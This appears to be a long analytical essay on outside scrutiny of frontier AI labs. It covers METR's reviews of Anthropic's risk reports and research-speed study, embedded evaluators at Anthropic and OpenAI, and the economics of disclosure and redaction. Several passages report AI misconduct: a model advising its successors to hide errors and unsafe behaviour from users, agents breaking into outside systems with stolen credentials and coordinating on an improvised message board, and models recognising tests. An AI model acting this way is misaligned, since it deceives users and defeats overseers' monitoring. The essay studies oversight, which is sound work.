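A careful member of the public could have spotted the gap in the argument and the small number of respondents, but could not have judged the wording of the survey, which Anthropic shared with METR privately. METR also saw an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes. Some of this gave METR more reason to agree with Anthropic that the risk was low.

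The private evidence also showed that Anthropic was wrong to write that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five employees had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied, in effect, that a missing answer shouldn't be counted as a no. It suggested saying that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and that one had not directly answered.

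METR expected Anthropic to correct this in the public report and wrote a second review on that assumption. The expected changes removed one significant issue and one minor one, but four significant issues remained, including the gap in the argument. The correction would therefore make the report's account of its evidence more accurate without making the evidence much stronger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. But by May, METR had run its own tests of the model, and people had been using it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from months of public use can't inform an assessment made on the day of release, or any assessment of a model that a developer uses only internally.

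The review took about nine weeks. Anthropic shared its first documents on 6 March. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished both versions on 27 April. When METR published them, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

Anthropic could have redacted parts of the review or vetoed it, but did neither. It let METR tell people throughout that the review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. In METR's assessment of four developers, by contrast, a company could leave without anyone knowing but could not veto the report. METR said in May that it hoped to move towards letting Anthropic redact future reviews but not veto them.

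### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR had access to much more for its study of research speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account at length. METR got internal test scores, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, internal documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data and gave feedback. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics.

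The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and after October 2025:

speed-up = yearly rise in score since October 2025 / yearly rise in score before October 2025

It estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, meaning that Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. The data included three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

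METR concluded from all of its evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a right answer, and progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR then tried to work out what had caused the acceleration. It was confident that the computing power used in training had not started growing faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, although this number is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers still mostly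 used AI as an assistant, and it was not yet making major contributions on its own.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of how much AI helped them. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered quickly and faster employees don't necessarily make a company faster. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR was sceptical even of those.

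### Is twice as fast right?

METR repeated the test-score analysis with different statistical methods and sets of tests, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a similar answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested that part of the rise was a one-off jump, because Mythos came from an unusually large training run and such runs tend to produce one. Suppose scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in one year. If five of those came from a single large run, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's estimate of the actual speed-up was also about 1.4 times.

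This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about computing power. A company could increase its computing power at a steady average rate over several years and still produce an unusually large model in one of them. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had not redacted, and were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

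Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares the company's models with those of its rivals. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up, and some of its progress may have come from repeating what others had already done. Another is that rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. However, scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster even though AI systems are now solving famous open problems, so the index may miss some real progress.

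METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, mentions considerable uncertainty and disagreement within the team, and attributes the twofold estimate to "most" of the staff on the project. This disagreement is a reason to take the wide range seriously. If people who saw the same private data and could question the same researchers still disagreed, readers of the public version should not expect to settle the matter.

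### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has sped up dramatically, and the company had to decide whether it had reached it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document that it published with the model on 22 September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Six weeks later METR reported progress at roughly twice the old rate. The published figures were closer together than these two statements suggest:

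| Statement | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's August risk report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's November study, test scores | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's November study, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The Opus 5.5 figure comes from thezvi and the Haiku 5.5 figure from Infobae, which adds that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the first two figures and the policy.

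METR estimated the total acceleration in Anthropic's progress, whatever the cause, while Anthropic's September statement covered only the part due to AI. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. On that reading, METR's best guesses are compatible with Anthropic's statement, but they are uncertain enough that Anthropic could have been wrong.

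The policy's threshold uses a different test. Anthropic's progress has doubled if the company achieves in one year what would take two at its baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, though not necessarily all of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR's estimate of 80% would easily count as a substantial part.

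However, Anthropic and METR use different baselines. Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. METR uses 2023 to 2025 as its baseline, and warned that Anthropic's progress in those years may have been unusually slow. If it was, METR's comparison could show a doubling where a comparison with a faster period would not.

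METR's criticism of the August risk report is more serious than the difference in definitions. On 5 November it also published a review of the report's unredacted section on automated research, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had told the public that its research had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". If METR's figure of 1.97 is right, this was literally true, but it would also have been true of a speed-up of 1.1, and readers would want to know which Anthropic meant before deciding how worried to be.

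METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' November study, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. These views may be compatible, because she was writing nearly four months later about newer evidence.

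### Anthropic changes its answer

Anthropic soon came to a similar conclusion. As it prepared to sell shares to the public, it changed its warnings to investors twice in about two weeks. On 26 October it said that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had previously failed to notice one in time, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It had reached this view by considering how fast it was progressing overall and how capable it expected its next models to be, not by observing a doubling with the models it already had.

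Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, saying that it didn't think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements don't conflict, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the warning to investors covers progress Anthropic expects with later models. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling. This is sensible, since test scores can show that research has sped up only after the faster research has been done.

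Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether METR's study influenced the decision, which came five days later. Anthropic had already told investors on 2 November that it was close to the threshold. But METR had finished its work on 29 October, and Anthropic had to see the report before it could redact it, so the findings could have influenced that warning too.

Investors learned of the decision from an amended prospectus for an offering worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. Its policy includes some plans for this situation, such as recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models,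 and improving security. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay and the 14-day wait address the risk METR was studying, but the available accounts don't show whether its study led to them.

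### What readers have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Scripps News, the redactions limited how METR could convey more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

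Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing the pros and cons.

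The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, because a list of the methods that had sped up Anthropic's research would help any competitor, including careless ones. But Anthropic would also remove many of the same passages to protect its commercial secrets, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

Outsiders can check part of METR's case by testing whether the scores of released models have been rising faster. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, did something like this with public data. He expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by what he found. Ord's objection is also a good sign, because he could propose a different reading of the scores only after METR had published them. Readers can also see some comments from Anthropic's researchers and compare the timing of the acceleration with improvements in Claude's ability to write code.

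Readers have to take much more on METR's word. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. METR also saw no significant bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted that analysis too, and METR said its own view had changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic also keeps its forecasts for future models secret, although its decision about the threshold rests partly on those forecasts.

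As the exchange between Ord and Shlegeris shows, a critic can examine only the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and a defender can reply that the better evidence is hidden. Shlegeris may well be right, since METR said the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. So another team could have read the same 100 pages and given a different estimate.

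McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He presumably had access to the full evidence, so his agreement carries some weight, but he worked for a company that was about to sell shares and might benefit from appearing to move fast. A second group of experts with no stake in Anthropic could provide a better check by reading the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The Health Effects Institute took this approach with the air pollution data, where its own reviewers could see confidential records. The public still would not see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on one team's interpretation, and Anthropic would not have to give its competitors a roadmap.

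## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before METR finished its study of research speed, Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to take in embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation but sit inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. (Sam McCandlish of Anthropic described the study as separate from this promise, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced.) In most of the earlier cases, the developer chose which evidence to send to the evaluator, whereas an embedded evaluator should be able to look for it themselves. How far they can do so depends on their contracts, which vary a lot.

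### From a pledge to contracts

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise in an essay on 12 September 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog. Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters.

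Evaluators had been asking for something like this. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's other reasons include the risks of internal use and the importance of a company's own procedures, both of which METR had given in May.

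Apollo also argues that models increasingly recognise tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching or controlling them. An evaluator inside the company could instead read records of ordinary internal work, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

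On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. One of its four safety measures is a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters points out that the accord does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore comply with the accord while giving evaluators much less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

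In mid-September Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though in October they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. On 15 October Anthropic said it had also let in a team from METR. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in interpretability, or working out what a model is doing from its internal computations).

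### What the evaluators can see

The table compares the four arrangements whose published terms are the most detailed. It draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the parts of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

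| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People and time | Six people, length unclear | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Systems and records | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run |
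| Who sets the questions | METR | Apollo and OpenAI agree on four claims | Transluce, within OpenAI's alignment tests | METR, within the one run |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment from developers | Unclear | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and office space | METR takes no payment from developers |
| What the developer may redact | Limited areas, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
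| Who approves publication | METR needs no prior approval | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, with limits on what staff have told it | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Unclear |

Apollo's assessment is the most tightly defined. It will test whether four claims are true:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors.
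2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI had already seen a model leave instructions for its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

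The four claims follow a design that Apollo Research had proposed nearly seven weeks earlier. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, and borrows partly from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Ajeya Cotra of METR had doubted that this is the best use of outsiders, because companies' claims tend to be too vague to disprove. Apollo's claims are less vague, and one clear case of attempted subversion in OpenAI's internal records would refute the third. But spending four months on four claims leaves an evaluator less time for other problems.

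METR has the opposite arrangement at OpenAI. It can set its own priorities, including which failures to look for and which experiments to run, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for doing well. This seems a reasonable place to start, since agents learned many of the habits that mattered in the Hugging Face attack through reinforcement learning. However, METR would have no access to a smaller run that had gone wrong in a different way. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, which would cover its monitoring.

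Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. It can also use some of its own tests on the available models. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could make the models safer, but it isn't really an outside check.

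Apollo and Transluce have more time than testers usually get. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before release but received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Transluce's six weeks come to about 30 business days.

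Embedded teams will also have far more to read, and the extra access won't help much if they can't get through the material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up. He sells security services and had no inside knowledge of the arrangement, but the Hugging Face inquiry supports his argument. The team there had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its members, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

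### When an employee tells Apollo something

Staff can tell an evaluator what the documents leave out. But Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if the company attests to the information or Apollo has its own evidence.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week during training. Under the rule that Apollo described in its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, there are three possibilities:

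1. OpenAI confirms it. The company provides a formal attestation that the monitor was off, and Apollo can publish the fact.
2. OpenAI refuses. Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can tell readers that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.
3. Apollo establishes the fact independently. If it finds the gap in the monitoring logs, for example, it doesn't need an attestation. OpenAI can still ask it to redact confidential details.

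A rule like this makes sense because the engineer might be mistaken or repeating a rumour about another team. An attestation also puts OpenAI on record, so if the statement proves false, the company can't blame a misunderstanding with one employee. And if OpenAI refuses to attest, readers can at least see that it refused. In METR's assessment of four developers, a company could keep a fact out of the report without readers knowing that anything had been withheld.

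But readers can't learn much from a refusal. OpenAI might decline because the engineer was wrong, because the answer would reveal a trade secret, or because the engineer was right and the answer is embarrassing. Apollo says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but in the same summary it doesn't mention a similar condition for attestations.

The third possibility depends on Apollo's access to records, which covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods. If the monitor was off in a week outside those periods, Apollo might have no logs to check. OpenAI may also withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News, though it has agreed not to withhold information just because it could make the company look bad.

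The rule may also discourage the employees with the most to say. Apollo can suggest names, but it can speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Even when the employee is approved, OpenAI can tell from a request for an attestation that someone has mentioned the subject, and in a small team it might easily guess who. So an engineer who wants to keep a report secret from the company can't safely make it through Apollo.

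### Who controls the report

Reuters' sources said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, less than a month after Amodei and OpenAI had promised independence. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic disputed part of this account, telling Reuters it was not accurate to say that it sought significant control in all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose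 whether it had made major redactions.

These replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. A company that can redact anything confidential has considerable control over a report even if it doesn't approve the text, and Reuters saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators means that a new firm would have to build a good relationship with Anthropic before it could criticise the company freely. The distinction also conflicts with Amodei's original promise, which, as reported, made no exception for new evaluators.

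The companies mainly feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched could make employees less frank with evaluators, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies, which is one of the most useful things an evaluator with access to several of them could do. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban presumably applies to individuals and not to whole organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes OpenAI's protocols, which provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

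On paper, METR got good terms at Anthropic. Its embedded team can publish on incidents and safety practices, as well as on models, without prior approval. As recently as METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, with METR approving the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. How much the embedded team can reveal will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the permitted redactions, because the areas CNA lists are only examples. Anthropic heavily redacted the study of research speed, though under different terms.

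More seriously, Transluce's terms bar it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another unreleased model, it could not tell the public. METR and Redwood were able to write about the model involved in the attack in August, so in this respect an embedded evaluator has less freedom than the earlier visitors did.

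Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. This is better than letting the staff member who made a redaction decide the dispute, and the committee could act on a finding that nobody else is allowed to see. However, the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is evaluating. Transluce will also report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

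### Who pays the evaluators

In September, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide describes what is probably the same letter and reports a further condition, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

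Accenture seems to fail this test. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since they announced a partnership in December 2025, and it promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. A report warning customers about Claude would make Accenture's other work harder. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The two have also linked their plans, with each expecting to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

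Anthropic could argue that the evaluators belong to Faculty, a specialist unit with its own reputation to protect, and that Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic didn't respond and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases. If Anthropic also counts Faculty as a new firm, it could approve Faculty's reports as well as pay for them, and readers would have little reason to treat a favourable report as independent.

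The non-profits also have financial ties to the companies, though weaker ones. Neither Transluce nor METR is taking payment for its embedded work, but METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship" with them. An evaluator that has built its reputation on access has reason to keep it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

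Apollo has a different kind of tie, having worked with OpenAI to test methods of training models not to scheme. It may now have to judge methods it helped study, though that experience is also much of what qualifies it for the job. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire may one day want to reconsider, which would give it a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

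However, the companies probably influence evaluators more through the terms they set than through money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". An evaluator with its own funding can refuse bad terms but can't make the company offer better ones.

### Does OpenAI give employee-level access?

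Many safety researchers said in November that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

The best evidence against OpenAI on access comes from its own partners. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

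Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. Those messages can reveal problems that an evaluator wouldn't know to ask about. An evaluator limited to a list of approved contacts would have needed luck to learn about the agents' improvised message board in May, two months before any outsider investigated. Searching the staff's messages might have revealed it then.

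Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who had been the outside team's technical contact on the Hugging Face inquiry, also thought the terms contradicted Altman's pledge. He said the terms treat auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, according to *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a summary of a social media post by the Russian news site Pravda.ru. His exact argument may have been more careful than the summary, but he knew what the earlier investigators had needed, and his description fits Apollo's and Transluce's terms.

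Some of the criticism goes too far. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams. In Transluce's case, OpenAI can screen people for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want to do before giving outsiders access to its most valuable property. OpenAI could abuse this power, but having it is weak evidence that the evaluators lack independence. The article also treats different terms for each assessor as a sign of weak independence, but different terms make sense when one team is studying a training run and another is reviewing tests.

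In its defence, OpenAI says that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details aren't final. Ordinary employees probably can't see everything either, so "employee-like" access could mean several things. OpenAI is offering at least some of its assessors source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, which is more than most outside evaluators had seen before this year.

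I still think the critics are right about the pledge. An employee can normally ask a colleague a question without the company's permission, read about other people's work, and change what they investigate, but OpenAI's evaluators mostly can't. OpenAI doesn't seem to have claimed otherwise in its announcement. It said that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise. He was still glad that the pilots were happening, since no one had forced OpenAI to run them.

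METR's access at Anthropic is closer to what both companies promised, at least as Anthropic describes it. Anthropic calls it "broadly comparable" to the access its own risk assessment teams have, and those teams couldn't do their jobs well if they could speak only to people on a list. However, "broadly comparable" leaves room for exceptions, and the METR team had been in place for only a few weeks when OpenAI announced its pilots. The access will be easier to judge once it is known what METR asked for and didn't get.

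### Who else has a part

As far as the published terms show, regulators and affected people have no role in the arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI have announced. Each company chose its evaluators and agreed the scope with them. Hugging Face and the Australian government, which both had OpenAI's agents in their systems this summer, could presumably read the reports when they came out.

Krell says Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners. He objects that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. A bigger difference is that bank examiners work for a public regulator. The bank doesn't choose them or negotiate what they may report to the government, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The White House Accord doesn't change this, because it leaves each company to find its own evaluator.

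Affected people could take part without seeing trade secrets. The owner of a hacked system might ask Apollo to check whether OpenAI's monitors would have caught an agent using stolen credentials, and how soon anyone would have warned the owner. Apollo's fourth claim is similar, but it concerns whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning, and a victim would care more about whether somebody acted on the alert. A regulator could receive the unredacted findings that Transluce will give to the board's committee. OpenAI could also sign a contract like the one for the Guadalupe River facilitators, and make its evaluators answerable to a few of the organisations its agents have broken into.

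## What silence and redaction tell outsiders, and what the law can compel

Embedded evaluators can see much more than they can publish, so outsiders still have to interpret what a company leaves out. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s. They ask what a buyer should conclude when a seller knows how good a product is but doesn't say.

### When silence gives the answer away

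Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that buyers should assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds, and that sellers will therefore disclose everything they know. Suppose four developers take the same safety test and score 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of 10 (invented numbers). Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer got which. Developers can keep their scores private but can't publish false ones. If all four stay silent, outsiders will expect each to have the average score of 6, so the developer with a 9 gains by publishing. The other three now have an average of 5, so the developer with a 7 publishes too. That leaves an average of 4, so the developer with a 5 also publishes. Outsiders then know that the last developer scored 3.

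Economists call this unravelling. If it happened reliably in frontier AI, disclosure laws would be mostly unnecessary, because hiding a result would make a developer look as bad as publishing the worst possible one.

But the argument holds only if publishing costs nothing, readers can check what a company publishes, they draw the pessimistic conclusion from silence, and they know that the company has something to disclose. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when the last assumption fails. If some sellers have no information and can't prove it, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Buyers will think less of every silent seller, but they would think even less of one that published very bad news. So sellers publish good news and hide the worst.

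Dye's version fits frontier AI better because outsiders may not know whether a model exists or whether anyone has tested it. METR's first assessment covered four developers, and outsiders could not have known if a fifth had joined and then left.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. An evaluator invites 100 companies to take part in an assessment, and would reach a bad finding about 30 of them if they all took part.

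- 20 companies take no part, for reasons unrelated to safety. The evaluator would have had a bad finding about 6 of them.
- 80 companies take part. The evaluator has a bad finding about 24 and a good one about 56.
- Of the 24 with a bad finding, 12 withdraw silently and 12 let the evaluator publish.

Outsiders see 68 reports and 32 companies without one. Those 32 include the 6 that never joined and would have had a bad finding, and the 12 that withdrew. The chances of a bad finding are therefore:

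P(bad, given no report) = (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

P(bad, given a report) = (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

The second figure is the chance that the finding was bad, before anyone opens the report. Readers will then learn from a clear report whether it was, but a heavily redacted one might barely change their estimate.

Here, a company's silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that it has a bad finding from 30% to 56%. But 14 of the 32 silent companies have no bad finding, and readers can't tell which ones. A company with a bad finding therefore gains by withdrawing, because readers can then only suspect that the finding exists.

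If the evaluator announced who had joined, readers could tell whether a silent company had withdrawn or had never joined. The chance of a bad finding would be 1 for a company that withdrew and 0.3 for one that never joined. This would be fairer to the 20 companies that stayed out for innocent reasons.

The result depends heavily on how many companies stay out for reasons unrelated to a bad finding. If only 2% did, the chance of a bad finding given no report would be 0.92, close to full unravelling. If 60% did, it would be 0.36, and readers could infer very little from silence. Voluntary assessments of AI developers are probably closer to the 60% case, because most developers have never taken part in one and nobody expects a report on them.

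The model assumes that only companies with bad findings withdraw, but a company with a good finding might withdraw to protect a trade secret. If 5% of the 56 companies with good findings did so, the chance of a bad finding at a company that visibly withdrew would fall from 1 to 0.81. The model also treats findings as either good or bad and assumes that the evaluator is always right.

More importantly, companies would behave differently if everyone could see them withdraw. Some with bad findings would stay, since withdrawing would no longer help them. Others might refuse to join because they suspect a problem, and staying out would then be related to safety. An evaluator that makes withdrawal visible may get more honest reports, but from fewer companies.

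### Missing facts

The same reasoning applies to single facts within a report. If a company can remove a fact without leaving a mark, readers can't tell whether anything was removed. A marked redaction shows them that something was, though they still have to guess why.

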